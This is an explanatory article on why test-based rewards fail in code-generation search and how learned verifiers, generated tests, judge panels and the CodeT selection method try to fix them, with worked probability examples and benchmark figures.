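# Learned Verifiers and Automatic Test Generation as Remedies for Unreliable Rewards in Code-Generation Search

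## What is code-generation search, and why does its reward signal fail?

Code-generation search looks for a working program by having a language model write many programs for the same task and using an automatic score to choose which one to submit. The model is the generator, each program it writes is a candidate, and anything that accepts, rejects or scores a candidate is a verifier. Most systems use a handful of tests as the verifier. Each test pairs an input with its expected output, and a candidate's score is the share of tests it passes. Researchers call this score a reward, a term from reinforcement learning, because the search looks for the program that maximises it.

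The approach works because a language model's output varies from one attempt to the next. In *AdverMCTS*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on 300 problems from APPS, a benchmark of programming exercises and contest problems. The model solved 25.7% of them with one attempt per problem. Generating sixteen attempts and keeping the one that did best on a few sample tests raised this to 36.3%. A more elaborate search, which uses test results to steer the model while it is still working, reached 43.4%.

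These percentages depend on splitting the tests into two sets. The search can run its candidates on the public tests, which Li and colleagues limited to five per problem. A larger set of hidden tests, which the search cannot use, determines whether the submitted program counts as correct. Pass@1, the figure quoted above, is the share of tasks on which the one submitted program passes every hidden test. Outside a benchmark there is usually no hidden suite, so users find the failures instead.

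### A small example

Suppose the task is to return the second-largest distinct value in a list of numbers. The only public test gives the list [3,1,2] and expects 2. A generator might write a program that sorts the list and returns the second-last item. The program sorts [3,1,2] into [1,2,3], returns 2, and passes.

The program is still wrong. Given [5,5,3], it sorts the list to [3,5,5] and returns 5. The right answer is 3, because the two fives are one distinct value. A correct program removes duplicates before it sorts, but both programs return the same answer on the public test.

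### Best-of-N

The simplest search draws N candidates independently, runs each on the public tests and submits the one with the highest score. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) splits this procedure into a generation phase and a selection phase. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, writes the procedure's success rate as the probability that at least one of the N candidates is correct, multiplied by the probability that the verifier selects a correct candidate if one exists. Drawing more candidates raises the first probability, called sample coverage, but does not make the verifier better at telling correct candidates from incorrect ones.

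Suppose the generator writes twenty programs for the second-largest-value task. Twelve fail the public test because they crash or return something other than 2 on [3,1,2], so the system discards them. Of the remaining eight, four are correct, and four sort the list and return the second-last item, which is wrong when the largest value is repeated. All eight have a perfect score, so the system has to break the tie by a rule unrelated to correctness, such as taking the earliest program or picking at random.

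### Monte Carlo tree search

Best-of-N runs the tests only after every candidate is complete. In *Planning with Large Language Models for Code Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) argued that this wastes samples, because a single wrong symbol can ruin a program and the generator continues after the error. Monte Carlo tree search, an algorithm best known for its use in programs that play Go, uses the scores of earlier candidates to choose which partial programs to extend next.

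The search builds a tree whose root is the task description. Each node below the root extends its parent; in the version that Li and colleagues used, it adds one step of reasoning about how to solve the problem. The algorithm repeats four steps until its budget runs out.

1. Selection starts at the root and moves down, at each level taking the child with the highest value of the formula below, until it reaches a node without children.
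2. Expansion asks the generator for several possible next steps from that node and adds each one to the tree as a child.
3. Simulation has the generator write a complete program from a new child, and the verifier scores it on the public tests. In the textbook algorithm this step plays random moves to the end of the game. Random symbols almost never form a program, so the code systems let the language model finish the job.
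4. Backpropagation carries the score back up the path to the root and updates the value of every node on the way.

The standard selection formula, which Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, set out, is

UCT(s) = V(s) + w · √( ln N(p) / N(s) )

UCT stands for "upper confidence bound applied to trees". The variable s is a child node, p is its parent, and V(s) is the average reward of the programs the search has written by passing through s. N(s) and N(p) count the visits to the child and the parent, ln is the natural logarithm, and w is a constant that the designer picks. The V(s) term favours branches that have scored well so far. The square root is large for a child with few visits and shrinks as visits accumulate, so the search eventually returns to neglected branches, and it returns sooner when w is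 larger. When a new program earns reward r, backpropagation updates the average to (V(s) × (N(s) − 1) + r) / N(s), where V(s) is the old average and N(s) already includes the new visit.

Code systems often alter this formula. Li and colleagues multiply the exploration term by the probability the language model assigns to the step, so improbable steps get fewer visits. Zhang and colleagues do the same, and also replace the average reward with the best reward found below a node, which they found worked better.

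PG-TD, by Zhang and colleagues, was an early example of such a search. It built a program one token (a word fragment or symbol) at a time and used the pass rate on sample tests as its reward. LATS, by Zhou and colleagues in the same year, made every node a complete program, so there was nothing to simulate, and scored each program on four tests that the language model had written.

### How a wrong program passes

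The program that returns the second-last item is a false positive of the public test, meaning a wrong program that the verifier accepts. It is also a pseudo-correct program because it passes the public tests but fails a hidden one, such as [5,5,3].

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, reran programs that had passed a benchmark's original tests, using a much larger test suite, and found real cases of faults that the original tests had missed. One task in HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, is to return the positive numbers in a list. One candidate converted every number to an integer but still passed the original tests because they contained only integers. Another candidate failed on an empty list, and a third was correct in principle but looped so slowly that it timed out on larger inputs, and the original tests included neither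 kind of input.

The opposite error is the false negative, a correct program that the verifier rejects. Suppose someone adds the test [5,5,3] to the suite but misreads the task and writes 5 as the expected output. The correct program fails because it returns 3, while the program that returns the second-last item passes, so this one test produces both a false negative and a false positive.

Stroebl and colleagues regard false negatives as the lesser problem, since the system can keep sampling until a correct program passes. This works if the verifier rejects only some correct programs, but not if it rejects every correct program the generator will write, as the careless test above does. They acknowledge this possibility but say it is unclear whether it arises in practice. Their experiments could not show it because their verifier had no false negatives, but they expected model-written tests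 to introduce the risk.

Writing a test input such as [5,5,3] takes no understanding of the task, but working out that the expected output is 3 does. Software engineers call this the test-oracle problem. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define it as the challenge of distinguishing a system's correct behaviour from potentially incorrect behaviour for a given input, and they note that without an automatic oracle a human has to make that judgement. Running the two candidate programs on this input gives 5 from one and 3 from the other, which shows that at least one is wrong but not which.

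Some fields have reliable reward signals. For example, a proof checker accepts a mathematical proof only if it is valid. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) places software in a middle position because a computer can run code and check the results automatically, but unit tests treat the program as a black box and cover less than a proof checker does.

### Why searching makes it worse

A single attempt goes out unfiltered. A search sends out whatever survives the filter, and pseudo-correct programs are by definition good at surviving it.

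Suppose a generator writes the correct program one time in ten, the pseudo-correct second-last-item program one time in ten, and something that fails on [3,1,2] the rest of the time. If it submits a single attempt, the user gets the correct program one time in ten and the pseudo-correct one equally often. If the system draws twenty programs and submits a random one that passes the tests, the user gets each about half the time. The search has helped, but it has also changed the kind of failure. Most single-attempt failures would show up as soon as anyone tried the example in the task description, whereas nearly every wrong program that the search submits has passed the tests. Drawing two hundred programs would leave the split at half and half, a limit that Iyengar calls the precision ceiling.

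Differences in task difficulty further increase the share of false positives. Stroebl and colleagues drew programs until one passed the tests and found that this share grew with the number of attempts, even though each draw was independent of the last. Easy tasks are solved within a few attempts, so later attempts go to hard tasks, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong.

Tree search adds a feedback loop, because each reward affects which branch the search explores next. Suppose the root of the tree has two children. Child A carries the idea "sort the list and take the second-last item", and child B carries "remove duplicates, then sort". The program written from A passes the public test and earns reward 1. The program written from B has the right idea but crashes because of a small mistake, and earns 0. With w set to 1, A's selection value is 1.83 and B's is 0.83, so the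 search returns to A, where every further program that follows the idea also earns 1. Under the selection formula, B does not get a second visit until the root has had ten visits, nine of them spent on A. A search with a budget of eight visits would end before then, and so would one that stops at the first program with a perfect score.

Li and colleagues measured how much an unreliable reward hurts tree search by keeping the model and search algorithm fixed and changing only the tests that supplied the reward.

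| Tests that the search could use | Pass@1 on APPS | Pass@1 on TACO |
|---|---|---|
| Five public tests | 43.4% | 31.0% |
| Half of the hidden tests | 51.0% | 43.4% |
| All of the hidden tests | 55.3% | 43.7% |

TACO is a second set of competition problems. The search gained about 12 points on each benchmark from better tests alone, more than it had gained on APPS by replacing best-of-sixteen with tree search. Li and colleagues conclude that the search had already been producing correct programs but failing to select them. Their design supports a slightly weaker claim, because the test results also go back to the generator as text and shape its next reasoning step. Some of the gain therefore probably comes from programs that the model would not have written under the weaker tests. The bottom row is also a best case, because the search optimises against the same tests that grade it.

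In a separate count from the same work, 291 of 565 programs that had passed the public tests failed the hidden ones. The researchers assembled that sample to evaluate their own test-writing component, so the proportion may not hold for other models or benchmarks.

### Where the two remedies enter the loop

One remedy is to generate more tests automatically and apply them before selection, so that a candidate must pass [5,5,3] as well as [3,1,2] to survive. In a tree search, the new tests also change the backpropagated reward, so the value of child A falls as soon as a test like [5,5,3] is added. Li and colleagues' own system, AdverMCTS, searches for these tests while the program search is still running. Any test with an expected output raises the oracle problem. Some methods avoid it by generating only inputs and checking where the candidates' outputs disagree.

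The other remedy is a learned verifier, a model trained to judge candidates. It can score a program from the task and the code alone, without any expected output, so it can help break ties among programs that pass all the tests. It can also score partial reasoning before there is any code to run. *RethinkMCTS* (2024) uses an early version of this idea without training a verifier. Once a candidate passes every public test, the system asks the language model to estimate whether the code would pass further tests, and uses that estimate in the reward. The two remedies overlap when researchers train a model to write the tests.

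OpenAI used a learned scoring function and generated tests at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students that allows 50 submissions per problem. OpenAI (2025), *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, describes the system, o1-ioi, which sampled 10,000 candidates (per problem in one passage, per part of a problem in another). The model wrote programs that generated 256 random inputs for each part, and validators that checked whether the inputs obeyed the task's rules. The system grouped candidates that returned identical outputs on every input, then ranked the groups by learned score, errors on the generated inputs and failures on the public tests. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025) describes a similar pipeline that ranks candidates within each group by reasoning length.

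o1-ioi scored 213 points. Fifty random submissions would have averaged 156, and a limit of 10,000 submissions would have brought 362. The selection stage therefore recovered a little over a quarter of the points that picking at random left behind. On simulated contests from the website Codeforces, the same model's rating rose from 1807 to 2092 when OpenAI merely discarded programs that failed the public tests, and to 2214 with the full selection strategy. Most of that gain came from the crude filter. The contest is also a forgiving setting for a fallible verifier, since a false positive there uses up one submission out of fifty, while under Pass@1 it loses the task.

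A later OpenAI model, o3, scored 395.64 on the same problems within the 50-submission limit and without the hand-built selection pipeline. It did some of the checking in its own reasoning instead. When an answer was hard to verify, o3 often wrote a second program that was slow and simple, ran both programs on small inputs and compared the results. The slow program supplies the expected outputs, so the check depends on the model understanding the task. A model that overlooked the word "distinct" could make the same mistake in both programs, and both would output 5.

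## How much does an imperfect verifier limit the search?

The precision ceiling depends on how often the generator is right, how often the verifier accepts a correct program, and how often it accepts a wrong one. Iyengar combines these probabilities in a formula for the chance that the search submits a correct program. One can use the formula to compare the value of a better verifier with the value of more samples.

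### The success formula

For a single task and generator, the search draws N candidates, the verifier accepts or rejects each one, and the search submits one of the accepted candidates at random. If the verifier rejects them all, the search submits nothing, which counts as a failure. Let p be the probability that a candidate is correct, τ the probability that the verifier accepts a correct candidate, and f the probability that it accepts a wrong one.

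A candidate is both correct and accepted with probability a = τp. It is wrong and accepted with probability f(1 − p). The verifier therefore accepts a candidate, right or wrong, with probability

s = a + f(1 − p)

It rejects all N candidates with probability (1 − s)^N, so at least one survives with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N. A survivor is correct with probability a/s, however many others survive alongside it. Multiplying the two gives

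success after N samples = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

As N grows, the second factor approaches 1 and success approaches a/s, the precision ceiling. In the earlier example, the generator wrote the correct program and the pseudo-correct one equally often, so a equals f(1 − p) and the ceiling is one half.

If a task has p = 0.2 and the verifier accepts every correct program (τ = 1) and one wrong program in ten (f = 0.1), then a = 0.2, s = 0.28 and the ceiling is 0.71. The last column shows the same search with a stricter verifier.

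| Candidates drawn | Sample coverage | Success, f = 0.10 | Success, f = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| 16 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.93 |

With sixteen candidates and f = 0.1, the pool almost always contains a correct program, but the search submits a wrong one more than a quarter of the time. Sampling more candidates would not help at that point. Cutting f to 0.02 raises the maximum success rate to 0.93.

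False positives matter much less in a small search. With one candidate, they don't affect the success rate, because a wrong program fails whether or not the verifier accepts it. Iyengar proves that they lower the success rate by at most N × f(1 − p), a bound that grows with the size of the search.

It helps to rewrite the ceiling as odds. For every wrong program that the verifier accepts, it accepts

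p/(1 − p) × τ/f

correct ones. In the example this is 0.25 × 10, or 2.5 correct programs per wrong one. The generator contributes the first term and the verifier the second, and the verifier's term is a ratio. This qualifies the view of Stroebl and colleagues that false negatives are the lesser problem. That holds while the verifier accepts no wrong programs. Once it accepts some, a verifier that rejects half of the correct programs also halves the odds, and the ceiling in the example drops from 0.71 to 0.56.

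A stricter verifier can still be the better choice when there are enough candidates. Suppose a change to the tests lowers τ from 1 to 0.5 and f from 0.1 to 0.02. With four candidates, the change lowers the probability of returning a correct program from 0.52 to 0.34. With sixteen, it raises that probability slightly, from 0.71 to 0.74, and adding more candidates can raise it to at most 0.86. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) introduced Weaver, a method for combining many weak verifiers into one score. It also recommends that, when there are many candidates, a verifier be allowed to miss some correct ones as long as the ones it accepts are reliable.

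The formula assumes that candidates for the same task are independent. But generators often produce near-duplicate answers, which Iyengar warns may bias the results, especially when N is large.

### Hard tasks

Even when the false-positive rate is low, most accepted programs can be wrong. On a hard task with p = 0.02, and with f still at 0.1 and τ at 1, the verifier rejects nine out of ten wrong programs. But there are 49 wrong programs for each correct one, so it accepts about five wrong programs for each correct one. The ceiling on the search's success rate is therefore 0.17. A search that draws sixteen candidates submits a correct program 15% of the time, a wrong one 72% of the time, and nothing otherwise.

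The formula therefore needs the p of each task, and averaging p across tasks gives a misleading ceiling. Suppose half the tasks in a benchmark have p = 0.38 and half have p = 0.02. The average p is 0.2, as in the table above, but the average ceiling is 0.51 instead of the 0.71 that the formula gives for p = 0.2.

Real benchmarks are uneven in this way. Iyengar tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on a sample of 128 competition mathematics problems from the MATH benchmark and found that its attempts were correct 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would produce a correct answer to 96% of them. The measured figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

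An accepted answer is therefore more likely to be wrong when the task needed many attempts. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a study of mathematical reasoning, models this by treating a task that first passes after N samples as having an observed pass rate of 1/N. If the verifier accepts 2% of wrong answers, about 6% of accepted answers are wrong for tasks that need four samples, 31% for sixteen, and 63% for thirty-two. When human experts re-marked accepted answers, the share of wrong ones did rise with the number of samples needed. Language models given the same re-marking task underestimated that share.

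### Can a weak generator catch up with a strong one?

Stroebl and colleagues demonstrated the ceiling on real programs in 2024. They asked whether a weak model with a large sampling budget could match a strong model given one attempt.

They used the original tests from HumanEval and MBPP (a second set of short Python exercises) as the verifier, and the larger HumanEval+ and MBPP+ suites to determine whether a program was correct. The models ranged from early open ones such as CodeGen-6B to GPT-4o. They collected at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval and at least 50 on MBPP.

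They also dropped 28 MBPP tasks on which every program that passed the original tests failed the larger suite, since this suggested a bug in the larger suite. They dropped 43 more tasks across the two benchmarks because some programs passed the larger suite but failed the original tests. Removing these 43 left the verifier with no false negatives.

For each model they measured its accuracy on a single attempt and its accuracy among programs that passed the original tests. The second number is the model's precision ceiling. A weak model cannot catch up if

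P(strong model is correct) > P(weak model is correct, given that its program passes the tests)

The left side of the inequality is one unfiltered attempt, and the right side is the best that unlimited sampling can achieve. It held for many of the weaker models when the strong model was GPT-4o. The ceiling also rose almost linearly with single-attempt accuracy, so the models with the most to gain from sampling had the lowest limits. Most of this pattern came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP tasks, more than a tenth of the accepted programs were wrong, and the relationship was steeper on those tasks.

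Whether the inequality holds depends on the pair of models and on the tests. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (Galanti, Susskind and Malach, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-Coder models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The smaller models got eight attempts each and a set of visible tests, while the largest model got one attempt. Of the smaller models' programs that passed, the system chose the one the model had given the highest average probability. The figures are accuracy on held-out tests.

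| Benchmark | 3B, eight attempts | 7B, eight attempts | 14B, eight attempts | 32B, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 74.2% | 77.8% | 79.4% | 77.9% |
| HumanEval+ | 87.5% | 89.4% | 89.5% | 85.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 19.8% | 27.5% | 33.9% | 27.1% |
| BigCodeBench | 58.2% | 62.7% | 66.3% | 56.6% |

Using about a quarter of the memory, the 7B model essentially matched the 32B model on MBPP+ and beat it on the other three benchmarks, though by only 0.4 points on LiveCodeBench. The 3B model trailed on two benchmarks. These results are consistent with the inequality and show that a moderately smaller model can have a ceiling above the larger model's single-attempt accuracy.

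The comparison favours the small models, since the 32B model would also improve with eight attempts. When the models each had eight attempts, accuracy rose with size on every benchmark, so sampling did not remove the advantage of a better generator. The comparison still suits the study's purpose, which is to find what to run on a machine with limited memory.

### When a wrong program has a cost

So far this section has counted submitting a wrong program and submitting nothing as the same failure. In practice, a wrong program that passes the tests may be worse. Suppose a correct program is worth 1, a wrong one is worth −C, and submitting nothing is worth 0. For a task whose p is known, running the search is better than submitting nothing only if C is smaller than the odds given earlier. With f = 0.1, that limit is 2.5 when p = 0.2 and about 0.2 when p = 0.02.

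Whether sampling has positive or negative value on a given task does not depend on how many candidates are drawn, so the best number of samples is either as many as possible or zero. A finite number above zero can be best only because the task's difficulty is unknown, and each rejection is evidence that the task is hard.

Stroebl and colleagues model the effect of an imperfect verifier with two kinds of task, using values measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. The generator is right 87% of the time on easy tasks, which make up 58% of the total, and 13% of the time on hard ones. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. The chance that a given task is hard rises from 42% before the first attempt to 83% after one rejection and 97% after two. On a hard task, an attempt yields an accepted wrong program 22% of the time and a correct one 13% of the time, so after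 a few rejections the next attempt is more likely to yield an accepted wrong program than a correct one. With these values, the best limit is three attempts if the penalty for a wrong program is 0.7, two if it is 1, and one if it is 2.

They also measured the effect directly. For each HumanEval task they took 200 programs from a model, shuffled them 1,000 times, and stopped at the first program that passed within K attempts. A correct program scored 1 and a wrong one scored between 0 and −8, depending on the assumed penalty. With a penalty of 4, the best K was five or less for all four models they compared, and with high enough penalties it was zero. They did not penalize computation, so the low optimum comes entirely from false positives.

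The researchers could not explain why the size of the effect varied between models. The share of wrong programs rose sharply with K for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama and Command families, which could therefore use many more attempts when the penalty for a bug was low. The researchers also did not establish which penalty applies to any real deployment.

For every model tested, wrong programs that were accepted also followed style instructions less often than correct programs did. These instructions asked for a naming style, short lines or a comment on each line, and unit tests don't check whether a program follows them.

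### Better generators write more convincing mistakes

Iyengar returned to the same question in October 2026 and measured f for each model. On HumanEval+, f rose with the generator's accuracy, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. The Spearman correlation between f and accuracy, which equals 1 when the two rankings agree completely, was 0.97 across 17 models on HumanEval+ and 0.95 across 10 models on MBPP+.

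This looks like the opposite of what Stroebl and colleagues found because the two works use "false positive rate" for different quantities. Stroebl and colleagues use it for the share of accepted programs that are wrong, 1 − a/s, which falls as generators improve. Iyengar uses it for f, the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, which rises as generators improve. The first can fall while the second rises because a better generator writes far fewer wrong programs. For a weak model with p = 0.1 and f = 0.015, 12% of accepted programs are wrong, compared with 5% for a strong model with p = 0.85 and f = 0.31.

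Neither work tests why f rises. A likely reason is that a weak model's incorrect programs often crash or solve the wrong problem, which any test catches, while a strong model's tend to be nearly right and fail only on unusual inputs. The strong model's failures may also come from tasks with weak tests.

The rise in f matters for anyone who measures f once for a test suite and then upgrades the generator. Suppose the new generator has p = 0.8. With the old model's f of 0.015, the formula predicts that 0.4% of accepted programs will be wrong. If f has risen to 0.31, the figure is 7%.

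For HumanEval+ and MBPP+, Iyengar reanalysed the programs that Stroebl and colleagues had released, so those results are a check on their analysis, not independent evidence. The new evidence comes from CodeContests, a set of programming-contest problems, where Iyengar ran 80,403 programs against the public tests and the full suites. The three generators used there, two Llama 3 models and Gemma-7B, showed the same ordering. The generators in all these data are old, and the newest in the HumanEval set is GPT-4o. Nobody has shown whether f keeps rising for the models of 2026.

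The result differs for verifiers that return a score. A reward model is a trained model that assigns each answer a score, and the answer passes if its score is above a threshold. Iyengar used 19 reward models to compare the wrong answers of an 8-billion- and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. At a fixed threshold, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often with 16 of the 19 reward models. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, this happened with only 9 of the 19, about what chance would give. The larger model's wrong answers had passed more often at the fixed threshold because the reward models scored all its answers higher, including the correct ones.

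Recalibration therefore removes the effect for scored verifiers, at least on mathematics and for one pair of generators. A pass/fail test suite has no threshold to adjust, so a search that already requires every test to pass can become stricter only by adding tests.

### Choosing the highest score

Many systems that score candidates submit the one with the highest score instead of setting a threshold, and this changes the ceiling. When N is large, the highest-scoring candidate comes from the top of the score range, so its precision is the precision there. A random choice among accepted candidates would instead have the average precision of everything the verifier accepts.

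Suppose a verifier gives three scores, and the generator is right 20% of the time.

| Score | Share of candidates, correct | Share of candidates, wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2% | 3% | 40% |
| Middle | 15% | 10% | 60% |
| Low | 3% | 67% | 4% |

The score is informative, since candidates with high or middle scores are correct far more often than those with low scores, but a few wrong programs get the highest score. Success rises from 0.20 with one candidate to 0.43 with four, because most pools then contain a candidate with a middle score. It peaks at 0.50 with about ten candidates. By then many pools contain a high-scoring candidate, which is chosen over middle-scoring ones that are more likely to be correct. Success drops to 0.41 at N = 64 and continues toward 0.40. Choosing at random among the high and middle candidates would have a ceiling of 0.57.

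*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines the hacking threshold as the point where the true reward starts to fall. Tree search can also get worse as it grows, but that topic belongs in the discussion of verifiers that guide unfinished programs.

Whether success falls in practice as the number of candidates N grows depends on accuracy at the top of the score range. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) points out that with 64 candidates the winner comes from the top 1% of scores about half the time, while the usual measures of a reward model average over all of its scores. The paper also proves that success can fall with N only if accuracy drops somewhere as the score rises.

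Whether testing more candidates lowers the quality of the one selected depends on the verifier's scoring errors. If the errors follow a normal distribution and do not depend on the quality of the candidate, more candidates never hurt. If very large errors are common enough, the highest scores come mostly from errors, and adding candidates eventually brings the result back towards a random pick. The result can be worse than a random pick if the scores are most erratic for bad candidates.

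Gui and colleagues then tested 13 reward models on five public tasks, with 32 responses per prompt from each of four generators. In 6 of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, the responses with the top eighth of scores were less accurate than the average response. All six were on MBPP+, the only programming task. In four of them the damage was clear, with accuracy 6 to 17 percentage points below its peak by N = 32 candidates. In three of those four, accuracy fell from the second candidate onwards, so submitting a single unfiltered program was the best policy. MBPP+ is one set of short exercises, so the result may not extend to all code, but it suggests that learned scores are riskier for code than for the other four tasks.

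Limiting N recovered about 9 points in the six bad combinations when the limit was set on half of the data and checked on the other half. Setting the limit requires candidates whose correctness is already known. The ordinary measure of a reward model, how often it ranks a correct response above a wrong one, predicted the problem nearly as well as the accuracy of the top scores did. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead subtracts a penalty from the score when a candidate looks unlike the responses on which the reward model is reliable. On reasoning tasks, this removed the rise and fall.

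A scorer that works well on one task can be poor on another. Iyengar selected answers by their Weaver score and got 86% to 93% on MATH-500, against about 81% with language-model judges. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same method got about 43%, below the 46% to 49% from a single judge call.

### When asking more judges lowers precision

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to decide whether an answer is correct. A majority vote of k judges should be more reliable than one judge if their errors are independent. But if most judges tend to accept a particular wrong answer, the majority vote accepts it more often than a single judge would.

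Let T be the probability that the panel accepts a correct answer and F the probability that it accepts a wrong one, with a subscript for the number of calls. Since the ceiling depends on the ratio of these two, k calls give a lower ceiling than one call exactly when

F_k / F_1 > T_k / T_1

that is, when voting multiplies the acceptance of wrong answers by more than it multiplies the acceptance of correct ones.

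Iyengar gives an example with p = 0.4 in which 60% of wrong answers are persuasive. Each judge accepts a persuasive wrong answer with probability 0.75 and a poor one with probability 0.05. A single judge therefore accepts 47% of wrong answers, while a very large panel accepts all the persuasive ones and no others, so F rises from 0.47 to 0.6. If every judge accepts the same 90% of correct answers, voting cannot raise T, and the ceiling falls from 0.56 to 0.50. If each judge instead accepts any correct answer with probability 0.6, a large panel accepts all of them, so T rises from 0.6 to 1 and the ceiling rises from 0.46 to 0.53.

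Iyengar checked the condition with eight real judges, treating each call as a random choice of one judge. The answers came from Llama 3.1 70B.

| Going from one call to nine | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong answers | × 1.052 | × 0.75 |
| Acceptance of correct answers | × 1.026 | × 1.07 |
| Tasks on which the ceiling moved | lower on 61% | higher on 86% |
| Average ceiling | 0.718 to 0.717 | 0.569 to 0.638 |
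| Change in success (percentage points) | −0.3 to +0.1 | +1.2 to +4.8 |

MATH-500 meets the condition, but the harm is tiny. The eight extra calls per answer were mostly wasted there, since they didn't improve results. On GPQA they helped, and they helped more as N grew from 4 to 64. The difference lies in how convincing the judges find the wrong answers. On MATH-500, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

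Other panels show similar overlap. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models from seven families on three datasets where the task is to judge how one sentence relates to another. The average correlation between two judges' errors on the main dataset was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

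The nine judges were worth only 2.18 independent ones, and no panel with the same correlation, however large, could be worth more than about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time. The panel beat its best member by 0.2 points on one dataset and lost to it on the other two. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open models were worth 3.51 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

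Neither panel judged programs, and Iyengar's two datasets cover mathematics and science, so the size of the correlation for code remains to be measured. The condition still holds for any verifier that a system calls repeatedly, and would apply, for instance, to ten tests written by one model that has misread the task.

### Planning a budget with the formula

Iyengar uses the formula in a planner called SPLIT. The planner takes a small labelled pilot, typically 8 to 64 samples per task, and estimates how p, τ and f vary between tasks. It uses these estimates to predict the success of many plans and picks the best one for a given budget. A plan specifies which generators to use, how many samples to draw from each, and how many verifier calls to make.

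The test measures how many percentage points each method falls short of the best plan in hindsight on tasks outside the pilot. The simulated verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and an average of 10% of wrong ones.

| Method | MATH, simulated verifier | CodeContests, simulated verifier | CodeContests, public tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPLIT | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| SPLIT, assuming independent errors | 1.69 | 1.01 | 1.46 |
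| Always use the strongest model | 12.35 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Use the most accurate model per unit cost | 19.81 | 5.31 | 3.74 |

The gap on MATH is large partly because, at the smallest budgets, a single sample from the strongest model exceeds the whole budget, so the rule that samples from that model submits nothing. On CodeContests with real tests, SPLIT's lead over the same rule is not statistically significant.

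The second row shows the value of modelling shared failures. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B tend to fail on the same MATH problems, with a correlation of 0.80 between their solve rates. If their failures were independent, mixing the two would add 5 points. Mixing them actually added 1.6 points, and SPLIT predicted 2.4.

With the real judges, SPLIT stayed within 0.1 points of the best plan on both MATH-500 and GPQA. Always making nine judge calls lost 1.7 points on MATH-500 and 3.8 on GPQA. Nine calls do help on GPQA, but each one uses as much compute as writing another answer. Iyengar also used SPLIT to choose how strict a verifier should be for software agents.

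SPLIT is less impressive at forecasting. Its predictions for larger N, based on a pilot on HumanEval, were off by 1.7 points on average, compared with 2.1 for a simple curve fitted to the same pilot. The simple curve was more accurate for selection by highest score. The planner can tolerate such errors because it only has to rank the plans, and an error that affects all plans equally doesn't change their ranking.

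The formula also implies that a search that picks at random among accepted candidates can stop at the first one, because every accepted candidate for a task has the same chance of being correct. On CodeContests, stopping there saved 5% to 25% of the budget with almost no loss of success. Using the saved budget on unsolved tasks raised success by about half a percentage point. The gain was small because the three generators never solved most of the tasks. Even the best plan in hindsight reached only 16.5% success at the largest budget.

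## Can generated tests pick out the correct program?

A language model can write hundreds of tests per task, but it gets some of the expected outputs wrong. Selection methods therefore run every candidate on every generated test and choose a program based on the overall pattern of passes and failures.

### CodeT

*CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced a selection method that later systems still use as a baseline. The method needs no training because the model that writes the programs also writes the tests.

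1. The model writes the candidates, 100 per task on HumanEval.
2. The same model sees the task again, with an instruction to check the function, and writes tests. CodeT samples 100 responses and keeps up to five tests from each, so a task has at most 500.
3. CodeT runs every program on every test.
4. It groups programs that pass exactly the same tests, assuming that they behave the same way.
5. It multiplies the number of programs in each group by the number of tests they pass, and submits a program from the group with the highest product.

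One HumanEval task asks whether every number in a list is below a threshold. A group of 30 programs that mishandled the boundary passed 226 generated tests, while a group of 61 correct programs passed 218. Counting tests alone would have favoured the wrong group. CodeT multiplies the number of programs in a group by the number of tests they pass, which gives 6,780 for the wrong group and 13,298 for the correct one, so it chose a correct program.

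The method assumes that the model samples programs and tests independently, and that wrong programs are so varied that two of them rarely agree by chance.

The table gives results for code-davinci-002, the strongest model that Chen and colleagues tested. The last column is the measured sample coverage of the full set of candidates, which is the upper limit for any selection method.

| Benchmark | Random candidate | CodeT | At least one correct candidate |
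|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 47.0% | 65.8% | 92.1% |
| MBPP | 58.1% | 67.7% | 84.5% |
| APPS, introductory | 27.2% | 34.6% | 59.4% |
| APPS, interview | 5.1% | 8.1% | 23.0% |
| APPS, competition | 1.8% | 2.2% | 12.1% |
| CodeContests | 0.7% | 2.1% | 13.9% |

CodeT closed about 40% of the gap between random and perfect selection on HumanEval and about 4% on the competition problems in APPS.

Chen and colleagues checked each test by running the benchmark's reference solution on it. They call a test toxic if the reference solution fails it and some candidate passes. In the second-largest-value task, the test that expects 5 on [5,5,3] is toxic. A test that expects 4 on the same input is also wrong, but harmless if every candidate fails it.

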